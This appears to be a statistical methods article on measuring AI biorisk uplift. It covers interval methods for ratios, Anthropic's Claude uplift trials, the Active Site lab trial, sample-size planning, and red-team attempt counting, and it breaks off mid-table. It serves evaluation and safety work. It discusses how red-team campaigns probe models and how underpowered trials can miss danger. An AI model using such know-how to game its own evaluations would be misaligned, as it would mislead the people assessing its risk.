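In the last row, the control average is no longer significantly different from zero, so the confidence set includes arbitrarily large ratios. It also includes some large negative ratios, which are impossible when scores can't be negative. If the treated average is also close to zero relative to its error, the set contains every ratio and the trial provides no information about uplift.

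An interval with no upper end is awkward to report, but it cannot always be avoided. Franz describes a theorem by Gleser and Hwang showing that any method that always gives a finite interval for a ratio can have coverage far below its nominal level, unless the true ratio is guaranteed to be bounded. Reporting the ratio only when its interval is finite doesn't solve the problem, because coverage among those trials can also be arbitrarily low.

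Fieller's method is exact if the averages are normally distributed and the two arms' scores vary equally or in a known proportion, and approximate otherwise. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) notes that it also works for two independent groups of different sizes, which it usually needs to do in an uplift trial.

### The log-ratio method and the bootstrap

The delta method is simpler. It treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the two averages near their observed values, so their relative errors combine as

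√[(t × s_T/m_T)² + (t × s_C/m_C)²]

With margins of 13 points on both averages, the ratio's relative error is 0.56, which gives an interval of 2.52 plus or minus 56%. The log-ratio version applies the same error to the logarithm of the ratio, which means dividing and multiplying 2.52 by e^0.56, or 1.75. The resulting interval therefore can't include negative values, and it extends further above 2.52 than below it.

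| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Control average treated as exact | 2.0 to 3.0 |
| Delta | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Log-ratio | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Fieller | 1.6 to 5.4 |

The first row uses the plug-in approach, which Franz calls the "zero-variance" method and found in several published psychology studies. Only Fieller's interval includes a fivefold uplift, so the choice of method could determine whether a developer reports that the trial ruled out an uplift that large.

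Suppose the treated average is known exactly and the true control average is 3.8 standard errors above zero, about the same as in the table. The upper end of Fieller's interval then falls below the true ratio 2.5% of the time, as it should, compared with 5.0% for the log-ratio method and 7.7% for the delta method. The lower end is never above the true ratio with either of the latter two methods. The log-ratio method therefore has its nominal 95% coverage, but whenever its interval misses the true ratio, the interval is too low and makes the model look safer than it is.

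Franz's rule of thumb is that the delta method can be used when the standard error of the control average is less than a third of that average. Here it is about 27%, so the method is acceptable by that rule. But Franz judged the methods by total coverage, which counts misses at both ends of the interval, while an evaluator who wants to rule out danger cares about how often the true ratio lies above the upper limit.

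The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. A computer draws new control and treated groups from their observed scores, with replacement, and calculates the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios form the interval. This method doesn't assume that scores are normal, but nine scores represent a population poorly. The resampled averages vary about 6% less than they should, and this simple version also omits the extra width that the t-distribution adds for small groups. For the average of nine roughly normal scores, the interval is about 20% too narrow and contains the true average about 90% of the time. Franz's simulations also showed slightly low coverage with fewer than 15 observations.

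Pass-or-fail outcomes cause a worse problem. If one of ten control participants succeeds, 35% of the resampled control groups have no successes, and the ratio is infinite or undefined. Rubric scores usually avoid this, but no resampled control average can be lower than the lowest score observed in the control group.

Hwang's version of the bootstrap resamples Fieller's statistic (the difference m_T − R × m_C divided by its standard error) instead of the ratio. It can give an unbounded interval when one is needed, and it handles skewed scores better. In very small groups, its intervals still contain the true ratio slightly less often than the stated confidence level.

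*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) gives an interval with guaranteed coverage that does not assume normality. At the 95% level, the number of observations must exceed 40 times the variance of the denominator divided by its squared mean. With a control average of 25, that means at least 11 people if the standard deviation is 13, and at least 26 if it is 20. A looser interval can lower these numbers by up to half. For about ten people per arm, we would use Fieller's interval and check it against Hwang's bootstrap if the scores are clearly skewed.

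### Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the May trial, in which the consultancy Deloitte graded contractors' plans for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group scored 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13% and the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11%. Anthropic had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that one of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable.

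Anthropic did not define the "±" in these results, but it is very unlikely to be a standard error. With eight to ten people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 37 to 41 points. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a group that averages 25% can't have a standard deviation above about 46 points, even if everyone scores either 0 or 100%. To get a standard deviation that close to the maximum, the control group would have needed a few nearly perfect plans and many worthless ones, but Anthropic reported that every participant's plan had critical failures.

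The other two possibilities are the half-width of a 95% confidence interval and the standard deviation of individual scores. The same system card reports that Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% ± 0.30% of harmful requests. The 0.30 can't be a standard deviation, because that would be about 12 points for a pass-or-fail outcome at this rate. Anthropic used tens of thousands of prompts, so the 0.30 is closer to a 95% half-width than to a standard error. If the uplift trial followed the same convention, its 13 points is also a 95% half-width, but a different team may have prepared those numbers.

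Fieller's method gives these results for Opus 4, with one-sided p-values for the hypotheses that the uplift is at or above each of Anthropic's two lines:

| Meaning of "± 13%" | 95% interval | p-value against R ≥ 2.8 | p-value against R ≥ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% half-width | 1.6 to 5.4 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Standard deviation, nine people per arm | 1.8 to 4.1 | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| Standard error, nine people per arm | 1.0 upward, with no upper end | 0.43 | 0.18 |

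All three intervals contain 2.8. The first also contains 5, although a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject a fivefold uplift. The two results differ because each end of a 95% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the upper line, five times the control group's 25%, is 125%, which no group can score if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not publish the scale's range. If it does stop at 100%, the true ratio can be in the upper part of the interval only if the control group scored better than such people usually would.

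### How well the trial supports the decision

Anthropic called the Opus 4 result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is the company's name for a stricter set of safeguards and security measures. Anthropic then applied these to the model as a precaution, but said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

The trial gives very little evidence about whether the true uplift ratio is above or below 2.8. If the true ratio were exactly 2.8, a trial like this one would give a ratio of 2.53 or lower about a third of the time. A developer who looked only at the estimate of 2.53 could still have called the risk acceptable, because the estimate is below 2.8. The trial does show that the model helped people write better plans, and it gives some evidence against a fivefold uplift.

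The decision had other support. Deloitte's red-teamers noted substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, and the model scored 0.83 on one automated virology task, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considered evidence for ASL-3. Ho and Berg thought the evaluations were weak evidence that models enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but considered the precaution largely justified because the evaluations could not rule out that possibility.

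Anthropic was more definite about Sonnet 4, which it said "does not meet the ASL-3 bar". It had also judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the previous model, to be below the same two lines. In that earlier system card, Anthropic reported one trial with outside participants and one with its own staff. The same calculation for all four comparisons gives:

| Comparison | Control | With the model | Ratio | 95% interval if "±" is a half-width | If it is a standard deviation |
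|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, outside participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.7 | Arm sizes not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 | 1.3 to 3.5 | Arm sizes not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.7 | 1.0 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.5 | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.8 to 4.1 |

If the "±" is a half-width, none of these trials ruled out an uplift above 2.8 by itself, including the trials for models that Anthropic released with weaker safeguards. If it is a standard deviation, the Sonnet 4 trial narrowly ruled it out. Anthropic also tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that it thought was probably less capable than the final one. It had other evidence for both models, such as weaker results with expert red-teamers. Still, readers can't tell how much the Sonnet 4 trial contributed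 without knowing what the "±" means.

Intervals of this kind do not account for changes in grading. When Deloitte updated its rubric, the uplift for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53.

### From ratios to critical failures

Anthropic's later trials used the harder task of writing a protocol for making a virus. Graders count how many of 18 critical failures each protocol contains. Any one of these failures would probably ruin the procedure.

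| Model | People in the control arm | People with the model | Average critical failures | What Anthropic would have considered notable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 10 | 5.8 | A ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 failures |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 10 | 6.6 | Fewer than 1.8 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 6 | 12 | 4.3 | Fewer than 1.8 failures |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.668 with the model and an uplift of 1.97, which implies a control average of about 0.34. It gave no interval in the text. If the scores in each arm had a standard deviation of 13 points, Fieller's interval would run from 1.5 to 2.7. Anthropic had registered the threshold of 2 in advance and treated 1.97 as below it. Six months earlier, it had treated 2.53 as too close to a threshold of 2.8, even though that gap was much wider. The two thresholds had different purposes, since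 Anthropic described the later one as highly conservative and as a signal of growing capability, not a limit on acceptable risk. The protocols also had too many critical failures to meet the other criterion. But the ratio by itself gave almost no evidence that the true uplift was below 2.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the ratio from this trial's threshold and lowered the limit on critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, after consulting experts about what stops a written protocol from working in practice. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, which missed both limits. It did matter for the next model in the table, Mythos Preview, because its group's average of 4.3 would have counted as notable under the old limit.

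An absolute limit on failures removes the uncertain baseline from the test. Anthropic reported that the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, so even the best result was above the limit of 1.8, and a statistical test is hardly necessary. But a failure count alone doesn't measure what the model adds.

The ratio would have been hard to use with only six control participants. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results, gives an average score of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for five runs in which the model worked as an agent without a human participant. The ratio is 2.5, and with the same assumed standard deviation of 13 points, its 95% interval would run from 1.6 to 4.6.

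Anthropic still used control groups. In a separate trial for Opus 4.6, it split 20 molecular biologists into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and asked them to design novel biological workflows. The model group scored about twice as high, but the registered threshold required both a significant difference between the groups and some participants who fully succeeded, and graders judged no plan both highly creative and likely to work.

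By the time of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was weighing all the evidence to decide whether a model had crossed its threshold for novel weapons, and its stated reasons did not include an uplift ratio. It judged Mythos 5 to be near the threshold but not over it. Some of the strongest evidence for crossing came from an exercise in which teams of general biologists using the model outperformed plant-disease specialists on a plant-disease problem. The main evidence against was that the model was weak at original design and had poor strategic judgment. Anthropic still uses the doubling criterion for AI research.

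Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an existing model. Such a comparison can let a developer avoid a new human trial, but any remaining uncertainty about the older model carries over to the new one. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later release, urges Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants and to develop new tests with third parties.

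## Deciding how large each group must be

Most uplift trials have been small. Gupta and colleagues list earlier ones with 8, 10, 57 and 100 participants, and call the one with five people in each arm underpowered. If a model raised the true success rate from 10% to 50%, Fisher's exact test at the 5% level would detect the rise in only 12% of trials that small. With ten people per arm, it would detect the rise in 47% of trials. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for 95% power, which would require about 31 people per arm.

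Those group sizes depend on the baseline as much as on the uplift. Detecting a fivefold rise takes about 76 people per arm if the baseline is 5%, but about 440 if it is 1%, because so few people succeed in either arm.

### The smaller arm limits the power

An evaluator who is short of control participants might try to make up for it with a larger treated arm. This helps at first. Here is the power of Fisher's test to detect a rise from 10% to 50%:

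| Control arm | Treated arm | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 47% |
| 10 | 20 | 61% |
| 15 | 15 | 67% |
| 20 | 10 | 63% |
| 10 | 100 | 78% |
| 10 | Unlimited | 74% |

The variance of the difference between the two observed rates explains the ceiling:

p_T(1 − p_T)/n_T + p_C(1 − p_C)/n_C

Adding treated participants shrinks only the first term. With an unlimited number of them, that term would be zero and the evaluator would know that the treated rate is exactly 50%. All the remaining uncertainty would come from the ten control participants.

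If the model added nothing, the control arm's true rate would also be 50%, and its observed rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.25/10), or 15.8 percentage points. For a 5% test, the observed control rate must be at least 1.645 × 15.8 = 26 points below 50%, so it must be 24% or less. The true control rate is 10%, so the observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.09/10), or 9.5 points. The 24% cutoff is about 1.5 standard deviations above 10%, which would give the test a power of 93%.

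The power falls to 74% because the number of successes must be a whole number. Two successes among the ten control participants give an exact p-value of 0.055, so the test rejects only if the control arm has one success or none, which happens 73.6% of the time. With 100 treated participants, the power is slightly higher because the treated arm sometimes exceeds 50% by luck, and the test then rejects even with two control successes. Adding treated participants beyond 100 increases the power by almost nothing.

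### How to divide the participants

For a threshold ratio R*, the evaluator compares p_T with R* × p_C. Let σ_T and σ_C be the standard deviations of individual outcomes in the two arms. The variance of the comparison is

σ_T²/n_T + R*² × σ_C²/n_C

One more treated participant reduces this by about σ_T²/n_T², and one more control participant reduces it by about R*² × σ_C²/n_C². The best split for a fixed budget is the one where the last dollar buys the same reduction in either arm:

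n_C/n_T = R* × (σ_C/σ_T) × √(cost of a treated participant / cost of a control participant)

If each control costs a quarter as much, the evaluator should recruit twice as many controls. If controls' scores vary half as much, as they might when almost everyone without the model writes a poor plan, the evaluator needs only half as many. When the evaluator is testing only whether there is any uplift, R* is 1, so the two groups should be the same size if their costs and variation are equal.

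When the threshold is five times the baseline, an error of one percentage point in the baseline moves the threshold by five points, so most participants should be in the control group. If the model is harmless, outcomes vary equally in both groups, and the formula gives five control participants for every treated one.

This formula assumes large samples, and small trials don't follow it closely. The exact ratio test is based on how the successes split between the arms. If the model is harmless and the trial has 16 successes in total, the test rules out a fivefold uplift 89% of the time with equal arms, 87% with two controls per treated participant and 92% with three. The test's whole-number cutoffs affect these percentages about as much as the ratio of controls to treated participants does. An evaluator can compare a few candidate designs before recruiting by enumerating their possible outcomes,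 as when checking a test's error rate.

### Ruling danger out takes more people

With equal arms, the power to clear a harmless model depends almost entirely on the total number of successes. For 95% power at the 5% level, the exact ratio test needs roughly these totals:

| Uplift to rule out | Successes needed, both arms | People per arm, 10% baseline | People per arm, 1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
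| Fivefold | 21 | 105 | 1,050 |
| 2.8-fold | 43 | 215 | 2,150 |
| Twofold | 92 | 460 | 4,600 |

At a 10% baseline, about 31 people per arm are enough to detect a fivefold uplift, but ruling out that uplift for a harmless model takes 105 per arm. The harmless model requires more people because its users succeed only at the baseline rate, which gives the evaluator fewer successes to compare.

### The Active Site trial

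The largest laboratory trial so far shows that a sensible plan can easily go wrong. The organization Active Site ran it with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

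Participants worked alone on five tasks: pipetting accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them an objective for each task but no protocol, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before random assignment. The treated arm could then use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The control arm had search engines, textbooks and YouTube, with LLMs blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from.

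The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. The researchers planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 75 people per arm for 90% power, which is close to the 76 and 77 they got. (At the 0.005 level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims, the same plan would have needed about 131.)

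Five of the 76 control participants and four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed the sequence. The estimated uplift ratio is 0.79, with a published 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. These counts include everyone assigned to an arm, so the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions count as failures.

| Task | Control, planned | Control, observed | With LLMs, planned | With LLMs, observed |
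|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The plan's assumptions were close for cell culture and badly wrong for the other two tasks. The largest assumed gain in percentage points was for cloning, where the LLM arm did slightly worse than the control arm.

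### How a wrong baseline removed the power

At the planned rates, the control arm would have had about 14 successes and the treated arm about 31. The control arm had only five. If the true baseline were 18.8%, five or fewer successes would occur only 0.2% of the time, so bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

Suppose the planned uplift, a ratio of 2.15, had been correct and only the baseline was wrong. At a baseline of 6.6%, the treated rate would be 14.1%, and the difference between the arms would shrink from 21.6 points to 7.6. The planned test's power would fall from 90% to about 46%, and restoring it to 90% would take about 277 people per arm.

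The researchers calculated post hoc that their study had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. At a 6.6% baseline, these odds ratios correspond to uplift ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7. Fisher's test, which they ended up using, has less power, roughly 24% and 58%. All of these figures are correct only if the true baseline equals the observed one, but five successes in 76 are compatible with a true baseline anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

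In a companion forecasting study, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters had already predicted rates of 12% without LLMs and 27% with them. At those rates, the trial would have had about 75% power, and reaching 90% would have required about 118 people per arm. Their forecasts were also too optimistic, but planning the trial around their baseline would still have helped.

The researchers planned for a baseline of 18.8%, partly because they assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would also be more likely to succeed at virus production. Without that correlation, the planned control rates for the separate tasks multiply to 13%. An evaluator who builds a baseline out of several steps should calculate the sample size for a range of correlations and use the largest.

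### What nine successes can rule out

The odds-ratio test has already ruled out a fivefold uplift in this trial. The exact ratio test also rules it out, with a p-value of about 0.009, but narrowly fails to rule out a 2.8-fold uplift at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.058.

With only nine successes, we would trust the interval from inverting the exact ratio test, 0.16 to 3.7, over the narrower published one. The published interval looks stronger because it ends at 2.62, which would exclude 2.8 even at the 2.5% level. However, it comes from Koopman's method, which the researchers call exact but which relies on a large-sample approximation.

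Anthropic set the lines at 2.8 and 5 for scores on written plans, while Active Site counted people who finished practical work in a laboratory. Nobody has shown that the same ratio means the same risk in both settings. To use Active Site's trial to show that a model is below Anthropic's lines, a developer would first have to argue that the lines apply to laboratory success.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers say what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to show. If the model is harmless and there are nine successes, the exact ratio test has 75% power to rule out a fivefold uplift and 25% power to rule out a doubling.

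### Learning the baseline in time

The Active Site researchers suggest larger pilots, or longer trials that give more people time to finish. A pilot to estimate the baseline needs only control participants, but it can't be tiny. With ten people, the chance of seeing no successes is about 50% if the true baseline is 6.6%, and still 12% if it is 18.8%. A pilot of forty distinguishes the two baselines much better. The chance that three or fewer people succeed is 73% at the lower baseline and only 4% at the higher one.

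Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. METR (2026) notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. A control-only pilot partly avoids this problem because an evaluator can run it before the new model exists, provided the tasks and the control arm's tools stay the same.

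The evaluator can also re-estimate the sample size partway through the trial without unblinding it. A statistician looks at the total number of successes but not at how many came from each arm. If the total is lower than expected, the evaluator recruits more people.

This is safe because, when successes are rare, their total number provides almost no information about the ratio. The exact ratio test works for the same reason. Looking at how the successes split between the groups would not be safe, because an evaluator could stop whenever the split happened to favor the conclusion they wanted.

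In the Active Site trial, a blinded statistician would have seen nine successes among 153 people, or 5.9%, compared with the 29.6% implied by the plan. Using the planned ratio of 2.15, the statistician would have calculated that each arm needed more than 500 people. This number is higher than 277 because the statistician would have had to assume that most of the nine successes came from the treated arm.

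Acting on that number would have been hard. All the participants started together, so the shortfall would have become clear only near the end, and fixing it would have meant recruiting new groups. The models had also changed by then, since the treated arm gained access to two new ones during the last three weeks. Re-estimation suits trials that recruit in waves, and it needs a rule for what to do when a newer model becomes available between waves.

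### Counting partial progress

If few people finish a task, an evaluator can measure how far each person got. The Active Site researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the LLM arm than of the control group reached every step except the final step of cloning.

Twenty-one out of 22 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same people pass through the steps in order and an early lead carries forward. The researchers therefore also fitted an ordinal regression, which uses the furthest step each person reached in a task. The estimated probability that LLMs helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks. This is moderate evidence, but much stronger than the completion counts provide.

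The steps have to be coded correctly, and one of these was not. The trial recorded 56 people in the LLM arm as having requested the correct materials for cloning. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, rechecked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested wrong DNA fragments along with the right ones. Only 33 used the right fragments in their last attempt, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded. The original coding made it seem that most people had failed for lack of hands-on skill, but nearly half of the 56 had failed at an earlier step, often because of bad advice from an LLM.

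Early steps can also be a misleading measure, because a model that helps many people start a virus protocol but nobody finish it would score well on them while adding little danger. An evaluator using steps for a threshold decision should choose them in advance and explain why reaching them matters. For a developer trying to rule danger out, an increase in partial progress is mainly a warning about the next model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back.

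Some researchers would put less weight on statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats small laboratory studies as a way to learn how people and AI systems work together, and argues that the usual rules about power apply less strictly to descriptive work. It adds that larger studies are still better, other things being equal. The notebook analysis is a good example of such work, and it explains why the uplift was small in one group of people. But a threshold decision also needs a limit on how large the uplift could be.

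### Pooling the tasks

The Active Site researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a hierarchical model, in which each task has its own uplift drawn from a common distribution. Data from tasks with many successes therefore help to estimate the uplift on tasks with few. The model also allows for differences in skill between participants.

For the three-task sequence, this raised the estimated ratio from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.69 to 2.35. For a similar new task, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that LLMs help.

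The higher estimate for the sequence depends heavily on borrowing information from the individual tasks. The LLM arm completed the sequence slightly less often than the control arm, but did better on four of the five individual tasks. If LLMs help with routine cell culture but not with choosing DNA fragments, averaging across tasks hides the lack of benefit on the step that matters most. The researchers also chose the statistical model after seeing the data, although three alternatives gave broadly similar pooled results. An evaluator who plans to pool should register the statistical model before the trial.

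A modest uplift on each task can still produce a large uplift overall. If someone needs to complete three tasks in a row, each 1.42 times as likely to succeed and independent of the others, the chance of completing all three rises almost threefold. So the upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task does not apply to a whole workflow.

Measuring a continuous outcome instead of a pass or fail is another way to get more information from each participant. When METR compared two models on a fixed programming task in a pilot, it measured the running time of every participant's program and could report the result as a 1.8-fold speed-up. This works when the measure tracks the ability in question. A program's running time does so more directly than the furthest step reached in a virus protocol.

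### Comparing two models on prompts

When the trial compares two models without human participants, each run costs little, so the groups can be much larger. They often need to be, because the behaviors of interest are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that detecting a fall in a model's rate of harmful responses from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,679 prompts per model for 80% power with a one-sided 5% test, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. Detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1% takes the same number.

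None of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined comes close:

| Test suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

A suite's statistical power depends on the assumed harm rates and does not measure the suite's quality. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. At a starting rate of 8%, four of the eight suites have enough prompts to detect a drop to 4%.

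Kaur distinguishes this comparison from the easier task of showing that one model's harm rate is below a limit. For a limit of 1%, that takes 299 prompts without a harmful response, the same number as for a control arm's baseline. Showing that one model is half as harmful as another takes more than twelve times as many prompts per model, because both rates are uncertain and the difference between them is small.

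Larger differences take far fewer runs to detect. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,830 runs per model, while detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 220. A developer with a fivefold threshold can therefore often run the test even for a rare behavior.

The developer can also reuse the reference model's runs in every later comparison, as long as the prompts, tools and scoring don't change. If there are enough of these runs to establish the 1% reference rate almost exactly, detecting a drop to half that rate takes about 2,000 runs of the new model instead of 3,679. All these counts assume independent prompts, and a suite with many variations on the same request provides less information than the same number of independent prompts.

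## Handling trials that are not independent counts

The exact tests assume that each person makes one attempt and that nobody's result affects anyone else's. Many evaluations don't work this way. For example, a red team of ten may try hundreds of prompts, or a few novices may answer dozens of questions each. The on/off model assumes even more, and an evaluation can break all four of its assumptions about photons: their number has no maximum, a source can only add to them, the astronomer knows the observing time, and each photon arrives independently of the others.

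### Where the photon model fails

The Poisson model's lack of a maximum count is the least harmful problem. A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, n × p, while a count of successes in n pass-or-fail trials has a variance of n × p × (1 − p). The two are close at a 10% success rate. At 63%, the binomial variance is only 37% of the Poisson variance, and with ten people the Poisson model gives a 5.6% chance of more than ten successes. If both groups have a true success rate of 63% in a large trial, a test with Poisson errors and a nominal level of 5% gives false positives only about 0.3% of the time, so it misses real uplift that a binomial test would find.

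A model can also lower the success rate. In the long-form virology task of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people with LLMs did better on one of the six parts and worse on three, and their scores fell slightly as they worked. Both groups received the key scientific paper, so LLM help with searching was less useful. An analysis that forces the estimated effect to be zero or more, as in a search for a new source, would report no effect and hide the possible drop in performance.

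The average can also understate the danger. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model. Another 8% succeed only with it, but it causes 8% to fail by misleading them when they would otherwise have found a good protocol by searching. Both arms then have a true success rate of 10%, and the uplift ratio is 1. Yet an attacker who tried both with and without the model could succeed up to 18% of the time.

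A trial has no exact equivalent of observing time. In the novice study, the time limits ran from 1.5 to 13 hours, and participants could stop early if they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. The running example has four successes among ten treated participants and one among ten controls. Suppose the controls stop after three hours on average and the treated participants after five. Counting people gives an exposure ratio, tau, of 1 and a coin-flip p-value of 0.19, while counting hours gives a tau of 0.6 and a p-value of 0.38.

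Neither count is clearly right. The hourly count assumes that an extra hour is as useful as the first, and it removes part of the model's effect if people work longer because the model encourages them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends logging time and effort and reporting results with and without an adjustment for time. For a threshold decision, we would give everyone the same time limit and count each person assigned to an arm as one unit. Tau is then known exactly, and any extra persistence counts as part of the uplift.

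Red-team attempts are even harder to put on one scale. Kaur gives an illustrative example of a campaign that would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and an acceptable one one time in ten. One failure of such a campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses to a fixed set of prompts, when the question is whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%. Counting campaigns and prompts together as "attempts" would make the exposure ratio meaningless.

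Red-teamers also change what they do as results come in. They often stop after a success, which biases some estimates. Suppose each tester has up to 20 attempts, succeeds on each with probability 10%, and stops at the first success. A tester who succeeds on the first attempt has a personal success rate of 100%, and the average of the testers' rates is about 25%. In a large team, dividing total successes by total attempts gives about 10%. The evaluator can also avoid the problem by recording only whether each tester succeeded within 20 attempts.

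Testers also improve with practice. If they try the reference model first and the new model second, that improvement looks like uplift, so the evaluator should randomize the order. Testers may also share what works. If one posts a successful prompt in the treated arm's group chat, everyone in that arm may start to succeed together. *Principles and Guidelines* advises evaluators to randomize whole groups when people within them can influence one another.

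### When dependence matters

Attempts can have different chances of success without making the total more variable. Suppose five people each have a 90% chance of success and five others each have a 10% chance. If their attempts are independent, the variance of the total is

n × p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ(p_i − p̄)² = 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9

where p_i is each person's chance and p̄ is the average, here 50%. This is less than the binomial variance of 2.5. If the evaluator instead draws ten people at random from a large population with the same mix, and each makes one attempt, the variance is exactly 2.5.

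Attempts are not independent when they share a cause. If each of those randomly chosen people makes 20 attempts, recruiting one extra skilled person by chance affects 20 results at once. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) use a simple model in which each result is the sum of a shock shared by the whole group, or cluster, and a shock specific to that result. In their example, a teacher affects the results of every student in a classroom.

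Let rho be the correlation between any two attempts by the same person. If each attempt has variance σ², the variance of the total from m attempts is

m × σ² + m(m − 1) × rho × σ² = m × σ² × [1 + (m − 1) × rho]

The bracketed term is the design effect. With 20 attempts per person and a correlation of 0.3, it is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. Ten people making 200 attempts in total therefore provide about as much information as 200/6.7, or 30, independent attempts. Even with unlimited attempts per person, the equivalent number of independent attempts could not exceed 10/0.3, or about 33.

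If two arms of this kind have the same true success rate, a 5% test that treats every attempt as independent will give a false alarm about 26% of the time in a large trial. Weak correlations also matter when clusters are large. For example, a correlation of 0.01 within a cluster of 1,000 runs gives a design effect of 11.

Correlation between attempts also matters when a red team finds nothing. With no successes in 200 independent attempts, the 90% upper limit on the success rate is 1.1%. Suppose instead that ten testers make 20 attempts each, and their success rates vary enough that attempts by the same tester have a correlation of 0.3. A common model for this, the beta-binomial, draws each tester's rate from a beta distribution. At an average rate of 10%, 55% of testers would then fail all 20 attempts, compared with 12% if all testers had the same rate. Finding no successes is therefore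 less surprising, and the upper limit rises to 4.0%. Without any successes, the data can't show how much testers differ, so the red team has to take the correlation from earlier exercises.

### Analyzing people instead of attempts

The simplest fix is to reduce each person's attempts to one number, such as an average score, and compare those numbers between the arms. If the evaluator randomized teams, each team gets one number. MacKinnon and colleagues advise against ever treating anything smaller than the unit assigned to treatment as independent.

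The alternatives keep every attempt in the analysis and adjust the standard error. A cluster-robust standard error adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster before squaring them, so it grows when results in a cluster deviate in the same direction. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered error was about three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

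An uplift trial may have only ten clusters, compared with hundreds in DROP. Kahan, Forbes and colleagues (2016), in *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, simulated medical trials in which the treatment had no effect. With six clusters, a two-sided 5% test based on generalized estimating equations (GEE), which use cluster-robust standard errors, falsely found an effect 18.5% of the time. Mixed-effects models, which estimate the variation between clusters directly, did so about 8.5% of the time. Analyzing one average per cluster kept the rate close to 5%, as did applying small-sample corrections to the other two methods.

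Kahan and colleagues also reanalyzed a real trial of blood transfusion policies, with 936 patients in six clusters. The correlation within clusters was only 0.01, but the choice of method changed the result:

| Analysis | p-value |
|---|---|
| Clusters ignored | under 0.001 |
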